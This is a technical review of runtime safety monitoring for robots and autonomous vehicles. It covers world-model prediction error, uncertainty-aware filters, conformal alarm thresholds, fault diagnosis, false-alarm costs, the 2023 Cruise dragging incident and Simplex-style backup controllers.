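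In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally until the researchers increased gravity by 50%. It dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose each time it tried to stand and fell again. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball at a target when they tripled the gear ratio of its elbow to imitate a faulty motor. The average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, when the arm picked up the ball normally. Any fixed limit low enough to catch the fault would also have raised an alarm during the pick-up, so the limit would have to depend on the stage of the task.

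Domberg and Schildbach also hit a real 600 g quadcopter with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked clearly and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance.

These demonstrations do not measure reliability. Domberg and Schildbach set no alarm threshold, did not compare the method with any other, and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. They found that some changes were lost in the noise of the overall average, although individual variables often showed them. They also caution that the error does not measure danger. In a car, for example, an error along the direction of travel is easier to correct than a sideways one.

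### Avoiding predictions the model cannot support

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses predicted uncertainty. In one example, a simulated car must avoid two regions, but the model's training data never showed it entering one of them. When the model predicted a path into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe position, so a safety check on the predicted states would have approved the path.

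The monitor uses an ensemble of five to ten small networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next latent state. The uncertainty score is the entropy (spread) of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If the networks all predict the same distribution, even a noisy one, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. The score rises only when the networks disagree, so it reflects missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) rather than noise in the environment.

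Seo and colleagues set the threshold using runs they had kept out of training. For each run, they found the score that only 5% of its steps exceeded, then applied conformal prediction to these scores. A new run of the same kind has at least a 95% probability of staying below the resulting threshold for at least 95% of its steps. The safety filter treats any predicted step above the threshold as a failure, as it does a collision, and overrides actions that would lead to either.

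The first test of the filter used a simulated car, with 1,000 safe training runs and a forbidden region that none of the runs entered. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%. An alternative that scored only how familiar the predicted state looked recognised 56% of unsafe states, because states invented by the world model tend to look familiar.

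In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

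Separating disagreement from noise hardly changed the failure rate, but it let the robot finish far more often. However, the filter that used disagreement overrode about 38% of the controller's actions, compared with 7% for the filter that accounted only for known failures.

The largest effect was on a real robot playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays when the filter checked only for known failures, and in 8% when it also used disagreement.

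This filter never checks whether its predictions came true. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation, and they acknowledge that the model can mispredict even a step that looks familiar. They add a rule that halts the robot if the ensemble's predictions disagree even for the fallback action. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when they changed the colour of the target block, but it halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Neither the filter nor the halting rule would help the delivery vehicle on thin ice that looks like wet asphalt.

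### Judging whether a forecast is safe

A world model can also warn of danger by forecasting future images, which a second network, called a safety evaluator, classifies as safe or unsafe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested this on a simulated racing car that must stay on its track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car, the Donkey Car, that must stay in its lane.

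The evaluators worked well on ordinary camera images but much less well on the model's own forecasts, which become distorted as errors accumulate. For the racing car, the evaluator labelled 0.4% of unsafe camera images as safe. On 500 strongly distorted forecasts, which the researchers labelled by hand, it labelled 52.8% of the unsafe ones as safe.

Mao and colleagues reduced the problem by adapting the evaluator to each image as it arrived. Their software makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the evaluator slightly so that it gives the same confident answer for all of them. This needs no new labels. The share of unsafe forecasts that the evaluator labelled as safe changed as follows:

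| System | Camera images, original evaluator | Distorted forecasts, original evaluator | Distorted forecasts, adapted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The adaptation rewards agreement and confidence, so an evaluator that makes the same mistake on every copy will become more confident in it. The distribution shift in this test came from the forecasting network, not from a change in the track or the car, so the test shows how well an evaluator assesses poor forecasts. The evaluator cannot detect when a sharp forecast is wrong.

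The warnings were less reliable when the system predicted further ahead. With one of the best forecasting networks, it wrongly predicted safety in 18% of the racing car's unsafe cases at 60 frames ahead and in 36% at 180 frames. A simpler network that predicted safety directly from past images made the same error in 27% and 54% of them.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to set a limit on the error in the predicted probability of safety, averaged over groups of similar predictions. The limits held in 96% to 99% of cases, against a target of 95%. Because they split each system's data at random into calibration and test sets, this result confirms the method only under unchanged conditions.

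### Comparing the two signals

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted uncertainty with realised error on the same two-armed robot, which a technician operated remotely to handle cables in a data centre. The main failure was dropping a cable. Ward and colleagues trained a small world model on successful runs only. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next latent state. The uncertainty score is the average of these standard deviations, and the realised error is the difference between the predicted and observed latent states.

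For each run, the monitor smoothed the score over 50 steps and took its highest value. The alarm threshold was the 85% conformal quantile of these values in successful runs. Ward and colleagues had 14 successful runs for calibration and testing, which they divided in half in 32 different ways, and nine failed runs. The average results were:

| Score | Successful runs without an alarm | Failed runs detected |
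|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Realised error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Density model (best baseline) | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% |

Predicted uncertainty performed best. Realised error detected fewer failures than a density model, which scores how probable each latent state would be in normal operation. Ward and colleagues suggest that a large predicted variance is a more reliable sign of unfamiliar input than realised error, because a wrong model can match a single observation by luck. But the gap between predicted uncertainty and realised error is about 0.7 of a run out of nine. With seven calibration runs, no conformal threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight.

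The uncertainty score in this experiment also used new observations, because the model recalculated it at every step from the latest images and joint positions. In one run, the score rose rapidly while the robot was pulling at a plug that was already connected, before the robot dropped a cable. It also rose during abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data.

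*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking in simulated kitchens. The robot's controller commits to 50 actions at a time, or five seconds of movement, without using new images. A separate world model predicts the consequences of those actions, and a monitor compares its predictions with the camera images as they arrive. A small network combines the errors over time into a risk score. The alarm threshold for this score varies over the course of a run. Liu and colleagues calibrated it on 400 successful runs for each trained version of the system, so that at most 5% of successful runs should trigger the alarm.

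Liu and colleagues then disturbed the robot by pushing it, displacing objects or briefly shifting its joints. An alarm counted only if it came after the disturbance began and early enough for one of the tested repairs to work. CheckVLA gave a timely alarm in 77.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, with a measured false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The best detector that used the controller's internal state at the time it committed to its actions gave a timely alarm in 68.6% of those runs, and a detector that measured disagreement between several sampled plans did so in 64.8%. When they removed the actions from the world model's input, CheckVLA's rate of timely alarms fell to 48.6%, because an object lying on the table can be a success after one command and a failure after another.

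They also examined runs without added disturbances, dividing them by whether each signal was above its threshold:

| Controller's uncertainty | Risk from realised error | Share of runs | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 52% | 12% | 25.2% |
| High | Low | 14% | 18% | 10.2% |
| Low | High | 25% | 48% | 48.4% |
| High | High | 9% | 45% | 16.2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the failures happened when the controller's uncertainty was low. Realised prediction error identified about two-thirds of these, which left a quarter of all failures that neither signal detected.

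Differences between the two experiments probably explain their opposite results. CheckVLA's uncertainty measure came from the controller, not the world model. It stayed fixed while the robot carried out its actions, so it could not reflect an object slipping two seconds later. Updating it with every new image would have required about 382 extra runs of the controller's network per task, each too slow for the robot's control cycle. CheckVLA's risk score also benefited from training on labelled failures, including the kinds of disturbance used in the test. When the risk score did not accumulate evidence over time, it gave a timely alarm in only 66.1% of cases, slightly below the best detector based on the controller's internal state.

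Developers should therefore use both uncertainty and realised error where they can. Uncertainty is the better guide to whether a planned action is outside the model's training data. Realised error is needed to detect changes that happen after planning or that the model could not have predicted from that data.

### Warning time and the chance of recovery

Many detection scores don't depend on when the alarm is raised. Ward and colleagues used the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm raised after the cable had hit the floor still counted as a detection.

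*LM-X* (2026) reports warning times from seven real-world robot tasks. Its alarm responds to a sudden increase in the controller's uncertainty about its own actions, and is set to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The average warning came 1.54 seconds before failure, compared with 0.93 seconds without large-scale pretraining. At 10 m/s, the delivery vehicle would travel about 15 m in 1.54 seconds, which is enough distance to stop on a dry road but not on ice, where it needs 25 m.

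*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) also uses the controller's uncertainty, and sets a conformal threshold using 20 runs of each task. On nine simulated tasks, it classified 79.4% of runs correctly, and its average detection time was 47% of the maximum run length. The controller succeeded in between 30% and 70% of runs on each task, so on some tasks a detector that always gave the same answer could have scored close to 70%.

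A robot often fails its task even after a timely alarm. In the CheckVLA experiment with disturbances, a single repair led to success in only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and it caused failure in 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. With repeated repairs, 47.6% of disturbed runs succeeded, compared with 34.0% when the robot replanned only after completing its 50 actions. Liu and colleagues note that a correct warning doesn't help if too few actions remain to be changed or the controller has no workable alternative. Their false-alarm guarantee covers only the first intervention in a normal, successful run, so it doesn't limit missed failures or the harm done by later repairs.

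### Longer tasks, unfamiliar controllers and slow drift

In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), Ho, Ginting and colleagues trained one world model on successful readings of industrial gauges and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden dial. Each model has its own conformal threshold for deciding whether a video fits it. A video that fits only the first model is classed as a success, one that fits only the second as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly, such as glare. The method distinguished the three with over 90% accuracy, and earlier than a human observer, though that accuracy may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers also ran the method live on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

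Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, adapted that method for comparison with their own on longer tasks, training it on successes alone. Their own detector is a network that learns from the final outcome of each run which sequences of predicted latent states tend to end in failure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, for which chance is 0.5:

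| Simulated tasks | Average length in steps | *Foresight* | Adapted gauge method | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 253 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Multi-stage assembly and sorting | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Household | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

All the methods did worse on household tasks than on tabletop ones. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues report each method at the false-alarm setting with its best balanced accuracy in cross-validation. For *Foresight* on household tasks, that setting was a nominal rate of 20%, which would mean false alarms in up to one in five successful runs.

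Changing a robot's controller can affect a detector as much as changing its task. On a real robot arm, a *Foresight* detector trained on one controller's runs scored 0.56 at separating a second controller's failures from its successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on the second controller and tested on the first scored 0.94. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second controller sometimes recovered from mistakes, and that the first detector may have classified these recoveries as failures because its training runs contained none. An operator who updates a robot's controller should therefore retest the detector, even if the robot and its surroundings are the same.

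These experiments all test sudden failures rather than gradual wear. Gravity changes at a particular step, a broomstick hits the quadcopter, or a cable falls. If a gripper wears out over several months, the highest error in each run may rise slowly without crossing a threshold meant for sudden failures. Ho and colleagues collected all their videos within one month, which is too short to show such a trend.

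Calibration can also make an existing error look normal. Domberg and Schildbach's real quadcopter climbed more slowly than its model predicted throughout the flight, and a threshold based on real flights would accept that error.

Ward and colleagues warn that hardware wear and sensor drift can invalidate their thresholds, and suggest recalibrating during long deployments. But recalibrating on recent runs would treat a slow drift as normal, as an adaptive error bound does. A betting test that compares each run's highest score with those of the first runs could reveal the drift long before any single run looked abnormal.

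## Working out what is wrong and whether it matters

An alarm establishes only that the observations disagree with the model. If full braking gives the delivery vehicle 2 m/s² instead of 6, the fault may lie in a sensor, the brakes, the software's estimate of the current situation or the model of the street. The right response depends on which it is:

| Fault | Evidence that points to it | Response |
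|---|---|---|
| The wheel-speed sensor reads wrongly | An accelerometer shows 6 m/s² | Stop using the sensor and keep the model |
| The brakes are worn | The vehicle brakes weakly on every street | Take the vehicle out of service |
| The model has a separate range for ice, but the software took the road for dry | The result fits the model's range for ice | Correct the estimate and keep the model |
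| The model has no range for ice | Other vehicles also brake weakly on that street | Slow every vehicle in the area and correct the model |

An accelerometer can reveal a faulty wheel-speed sensor, but it reads 2 m/s² whether the brakes are worn or the road is icy. To tell those two causes apart, the operator needs data from the same vehicle braking on another street, or from another vehicle braking on the same street.

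Some misdiagnoses are much worse than others. If engineers mistake a sensor fault for ice, the vehicle leaves 25 m gaps on dry streets and loses time. If they mistake ice for a sensor fault, the vehicle keeps leaving 10 m gaps on ice and can't stop in time. If they mistake worn brakes for ice, the vehicle returns to normal speed on the first dry street and can't stop in time there either.

### Treating large prediction errors as surprise

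*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes an architecture that makes diagnosis part of ordinary perception. Most perception software interprets each camera frame from scratch and builds the world model from the results. In this design, the world model predicts what each sensor will detect next, and the sensor's software returns only the difference. To find lane markings, for example, the model projects the lanes forward from earlier frames. The software searches near the projected position, which helps it find a scuffed line, and reports how far the line is from that position.

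When a measurement differs slightly from the model's prediction, the system makes a small update to the model. This resembles a Kalman filter, a standard method that weights predictions and measurements by their estimated accuracy. A large difference counts as surprise and goes to a second, slower level of software with more general knowledge. Suppose a camera on a motorway detects a bicycle where the model predicts a van. The second level can use the traffic rules, which ban bicycles from the motorway, to conclude that the camera has picked up a picture of a bicycle painted on the van.

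The second level can respond to surprise by adjusting the sensors, the model or the vehicle's situation in the world. It chooses mainly by looking at which sensors disagree with the model:

- If only one sensor or one group of similar sensors disagrees, the cause is probably a brief glitch. The software ignores those sensors for a few frames and relies on the others.
- If the disagreement persists, the software looks for an outside cause. When low sun dazzles the cameras, the vehicle can move into the shade of a truck. In fog, it can work out where the lanes are from the radar tracks of other cars.
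- If many sensors disagree at once, the world has probably not developed as predicted. The software revises the model or, in extreme cases, rebuilds it from scratch.

Jha and colleagues use the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 to show what goes wrong without such a model. In the 5.6 seconds before the test car hit a pedestrian, its software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown. Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using her tracking history, so it never established where she was heading. In the proposed architecture, the accumulated track would count for more than any single reading.

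The paper is conceptual and contains no mathematics or experiments. Its diagnostic method relies on different kinds of sensors failing independently, which Jha and colleagues consider plausible. Ignoring a sensor that disagrees with the rest is also risky, because it may be the only one that can detect the danger.

Like any monitor that relies on observations, this one cannot detect an object that the perception software always misses. Jha and colleagues propose looking for such blind spots before deployment by feeding simulated scenes to the software and comparing each scene with the model the software builds of it.

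### From confidence in assumptions to confidence in a guarantee

Even a correctly diagnosed fault may not matter at the time. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, examines this using an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof that the vehicle will do this safely depends on six assumptions.

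Three of them always matter. The vehicle must be in a state that the proof covers, it must respond to commands as modelled, and its measurements of the pipeline's distance and direction must be accurate to within a stated limit. The other three concern the obstacle detector, and their relevance depends on its current output:

- When it reports an obstacle, the measured distance must be accurate and the obstacle must be real.
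- When it reports none, it must not have missed one.

An error in measuring the distance to obstacles is no reason to abandon the mission while no obstacles are nearby. The formula in the paper swaps the conditions for false and missed obstacles, which contradicts the explanation beside it.

A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. Murky water would lower confidence in the sonar, and a strong current would lower confidence in the model of the vehicle's movement. The probability that all the relevant assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because a vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails.

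Multiplying the separate probabilities gives the probability that all the assumptions hold only if they are independent. With four assumptions at 95% each, the product is 81%, and the true figure must lie between 80% and 95% however they are related. With four at 70%, the product is 24%, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 70%. Dependence therefore matters most when confidence is low, which is when the operator has to decide what to do. If murky water tends to make several assumptions fail together, the product is too low, which errs on the safe side.

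The team developed the idea further in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021). They calibrate each monitor so that, ideally, assumptions it rates as 80% likely to hold do hold 80% of the time. They also introduce a measure of error that counts only overconfidence, because failing to detect a violated assumption is unsafe, while a false alarm is not. They prove bounds on the calibration error of the combined confidence for two ways of combining the monitors, the product and a weighted average.

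These limits apply to the chance of safety itself only if the verified model accounts for most safe behaviour and a failed assumption usually leads to a real failure. A proof that assumed noiseless sensors would not meet these conditions, because its monitor would report the assumption as violated almost constantly, even when the system was safe. In case studies of an underwater vehicle and a mountain car (a standard control problem), the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

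Separate monitors also help with diagnosis, because the assumption with the lowest confidence suggests where to look. In their earlier paper, Ruchkin and colleagues left choosing a response based on this information to future research.

### Testing for harm instead of change

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raising an alarm only when a change worsens a model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. The developer chooses a loss, a bounded score for each prediction, and the risk is the expected loss. For the delivery vehicle, the loss could be 1 if the vehicle needed more distance to stop than the planner had allowed and 0 otherwise.

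The developer calculates an upper confidence limit U on the normal risk from data collected before deployment. In operation, the monitor keeps updating a lower confidence limit Lₜ on the average risk over the first t observations. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If U is too low with probability at most δ₁, and Lₜ is ever too high with probability at most δ₂, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. As with the betting tests, this holds under continuous checking. The observations must be independent, but their distribution may drift in any way. New brakes that gave 8 m/s² would shift the residuals and could set off a rank-based monitor, but they would not raise this risk.

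Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits' position was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye. In another experiment, a system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph and was supposed to omit the correct one at most 10% of the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog at three levels of severity and found that, with a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

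The uncertainty in U makes the test less sensitive. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 examples from before deployment gave a margin of about 2.5 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor raised an alarm only when the lower limit on the current risk exceeded the originally measured risk by about 7.5 points.

The test is also slow to detect late changes, because it averages risk over the whole deployment. If the delivery vehicle's risk jumps from 5% to 30% after 10,000 stops, the average passes 10% only after another 2,500 stops. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a developer can start a new test at every observation, but then loses the lifetime cap on false alarms.

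Average risk, like average coverage, can look acceptable even when rare situations are dangerous. The developer would need a separate test for icy stops, or a loss that gives severe failures more weight.

### When true outcomes are late or missing

The monitor needs the outcome of a prediction to calculate the loss. The delivery vehicle gets this only when it brakes fully, and in medical diagnosis or lending it may take months. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can use outcomes that arrive late or for only some predictions, but it can't react before they arrive.

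*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true error with an estimate from a second model, trained to predict the first model's error from its inputs. The monitor flags cases where the predicted error is above a threshold, and raises an alarm if the share of flagged cases rises significantly. The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

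They tested this on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. To create a shift, they left most of one group of cases out of the first model's training data and gradually reintroduced that group in operation. The error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the flags still caught 40% to 90% of the large errors. Fewer than 20% of the flags were wrong in calibration. After the shift, that share was almost always below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%.

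The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common in operation, and it does not cover missed failures. The estimator uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect a change that affects only the outcomes, such as thin ice that looks like wet asphalt.

Some true outcomes are therefore still needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the same running risk as Podkopaev and Ramdas. Prediction-powered methods in general use a few true outcomes to correct an estimate based on many predicted ones. The delivery vehicle could get its true outcomes from deliberate test braking.

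### When 99% of alarms are false

A good monitor can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a harmful change happens once in 10,000 hours of operation, and the monitor detects 95% of such changes but also raises one false alarm every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours, it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.94%.

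Whether the system should act on such alarms depends on the costs. Suppose a missed failure costs 500 times as much as a needless fallback, meaning an unnecessary switch to the backup. With one needless fallback as the unit, the expected costs over 10,000 hours are:

- 500 if the system ignores every alarm
- 100 + 0.05 × 500 = 125 if it acts on every alarm

Acting on every alarm is therefore right, even though more than 99% of them are false. It remains right as long as a missed failure is more than about 105 times as harmful as an unnecessary fallback.

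This assumes that the fallback always prevents the harm. If it works only some of the time, it must succeed in at least 21% of real failures to be worth using. The single repairs in the CheckVLA experiment rescued 16.9% of failing runs, which would have been too few by this calculation.

The calculation also assumes that a person or system acts on the alarms. A person who supervises one vehicle for 2,000 hours a year would get about 20 false alarms a year and a real one about every five years. That person would learn from experience that ignoring an alarm is almost always harmless. If an operator acted on only a random half of the alarms, the expected cost would rise from 125 to about 313.

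A better arrangement is for the system to fall back automatically and call the operator only if a second check confirms the alarm. If the check passes 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, the operator gets about six calls in 10,000 hours, and 15% of them are real. The check must use different evidence from the monitor, because a second reading from the same faulty sensor would confirm every false alarm that sensor caused.

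### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback can do harm if it depends on a wrong diagnosis. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

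Exponent's engineers found that the taxi's software had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. Tracking became intermittent within a second, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi braked because its software detected something in the road ahead, but still hit her at 30 km/h.

After detecting the collision, the software had to work out which part of the taxi had made contact, and it used the object's tracked position just before impact to do so. The pedestrian was lying so close to the taxi that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it.

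This error determined what the taxi did next. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision. The taxi was already in that lane, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not treat its position as a stopping place. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off with the pedestrian underneath and reached 12 km/h.

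Exponent concluded that the software's failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian did not contribute to this movement. After a collision, the software treats every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian anyway. Better object recognition alone would not have prevented the dragging, because the error was in the software's estimate of her position.

Other evidence was available while the taxi was moving. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, her body resisted the taxi's movement enough to trigger its traction control. Two seconds later, the taxi began its final stop because of a mismatch in its wheels' rotation.

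The software had misdiagnosed that mismatch too. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars* quotes Quinn Emanuel's finding that a diagnostic program attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel-speed sensor. The taxi stopped because that happened to be its response to a failed sensor. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 30 m.

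Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which has admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). But Exponent's findings on the dragging are unfavourable to Cruise, and they agree with the defect Cruise described in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, sees this as a reason to look beyond malfunctions to what a system cannot do even when it works as designed. Koopman thinks the taxi had enough recent information to indicate that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. It should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi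 was already pulling over.

Weighing the harms supports waiting. If dragging a person is 500 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the taxi should stay where it is whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.2%. An estimate of the person's position based on a glimpse of one leg could not justify 99.8% confidence that the road under the taxi was clear.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and issued an update that it said would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over five million miles in total before the crash, so road testing alone was unlikely to have exposed the fault.

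## Handing control to a backup when the model fails

The Cruise taxi began to pull over before anyone knew what it had hit. A backup controller that takes over before the fault is fully diagnosed can protect a moving machine only if it takes over early enough and works in the conditions that made the main controller's model wrong.

### The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

Lui Sha described the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The architecture has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and switching logic that selects which one acts. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, presents it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

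Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast but unverified program sorts the items, and a short check tests whether they are in order. If they aren't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts them instead. As long as the fast program can only rearrange the items, the user always gets a correctly sorted list, however unreliable that program is.

A vehicle's commands are harder to check because a command that does no immediate harm can still make a crash unavoidable. The switching logic therefore has to predict whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after it carries out the command.

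*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of the design. A monitor reads the system's state and the main controller's proposed command. It lets the command through if the backup could still rescue the system, and otherwise replaces it. The main controller can be anything, including a person. In May 2016, for example, it was a student F-16 pilot, who passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then took over, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

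The safety guarantee comes from the monitor and the backup, so developers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof. This makes the design attractive for learned controllers, which are very hard to verify. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

Some designs change the proposed command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching completely to the backup. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for one such design, a filter that uses a backup controller to determine which commands are acceptable.

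### How early the switch must come

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 mph has not crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no safety rule from states that are actually safe. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. If the delivery vehicle's backup can brake with deceleration b, the vehicle is recoverable at speed v when its gap to the obstacle is at least v²/(2b).

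For more complicated systems, engineers can calculate a recoverable region in advance, but the methods often find a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state while the system is running. It checks that the backup reaches a state it can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but the prediction may be less accurate the longer the backup takes to reach such a state.

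The backup must take over while the system is still in the recoverable set. Let m be the distance to the edge of the set when the fault begins, and r the fastest speed at which the system can approach that edge. If detection takes a time t₁ and switching takes t₂, the system can move up to r(t₁ + t₂) towards the edge before the backup acts. It is certain to be recoverable at that point only if

m > r(t₁ + t₂).

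For the delivery vehicle, m is the spare gap beyond the stopping distance. If detection takes 0.3 seconds and switching takes 0.2, the vehicle uses up 5 m of that spare gap at a steady 10 m/s. A backup that can brake at only 2 m/s² needs another 25 m to stop, so the original gap must be more than 30 m.

If the main controller is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the fault begins, the gap closes while the stopping distance grows, so the spare gap shrinks at up to 22 m/s and the vehicle needs about 36 m. Since nobody has fully verified the main controller, r has to allow for the worst command it could give.

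The detection delay is usually the hardest part to keep short. A check on single transitions, such as ModelPlex's, could reveal the loss of grip 0.1 seconds after hard braking begins. The betting test needed four icy stops to detect the problem, so it can take a vehicle out of service before further harm but can't protect it during the first stop.

Even the faster check starts only when the vehicle brakes hard, so the gap must already be long enough for the backup to brake safely on ice before anyone knows the road is icy.

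### Planning so that a fallback stays possible

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this requirement into the planner. MPC is model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They consider systems that estimate their position with a neural network, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions. One example is a delivery drone that loses its vision over a city. If its fallback were to land immediately, it could come down on a busy road.

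Their method rests on several assumptions:

- Engineers know the system's equations of motion and a limit on disturbances such as wind.
- Some other measurements, such as speed and orientation, stay accurate when vision fails, although they aren't enough for the normal task.
- There is a recovery set, a group of states in which a simple policy can keep the system safe using only those measurements. For the drone, this could be all the places where it has landed away from the road.
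- A valid fallback exists when the system starts.

At every step, the planner computes a main plan for the task and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only the measurements still available when vision fails, and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It must also stay within all safety limits for any permitted disturbance and any position error up to a stated bound.

Both plans must begin with the same command. If the alarm comes at the next step, the system has already taken the first step of a valid fallback and can carry out the rest without a new position estimate, which it could no longer trust. The system also switches to the fallback if the planner cannot find a pair of plans that meets these conditions.

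Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays within its safety limits if the alarm comes no later than the first position error outside the bound. To calibrate the alarm, they collect runs in which vision fails and record an anomaly score at the first excessive error in each. For a tolerance δ, the monitor raises the alarm when the current score exceeds roughly the lowest fraction δ of the recorded scores. The probability of missing a fault is then at most

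δ + 1/(N + 1) + D,

where N is the number of recorded faults. D measures how different the faults in service are from the recorded ones, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. If D is zero, a 5% limit requires at least 20 recorded faults. A poor anomaly score produces more false alarms, but it doesn't weaken this limit.

D is the weak point of the guarantee because engineers can't bound it tightly without further assumptions. It is zero if the mix of conditions stays fixed and the developer collects the data with the same planner and a perfect monitor. An unrecorded kind of fault could make D so large that the guarantee is worthless.

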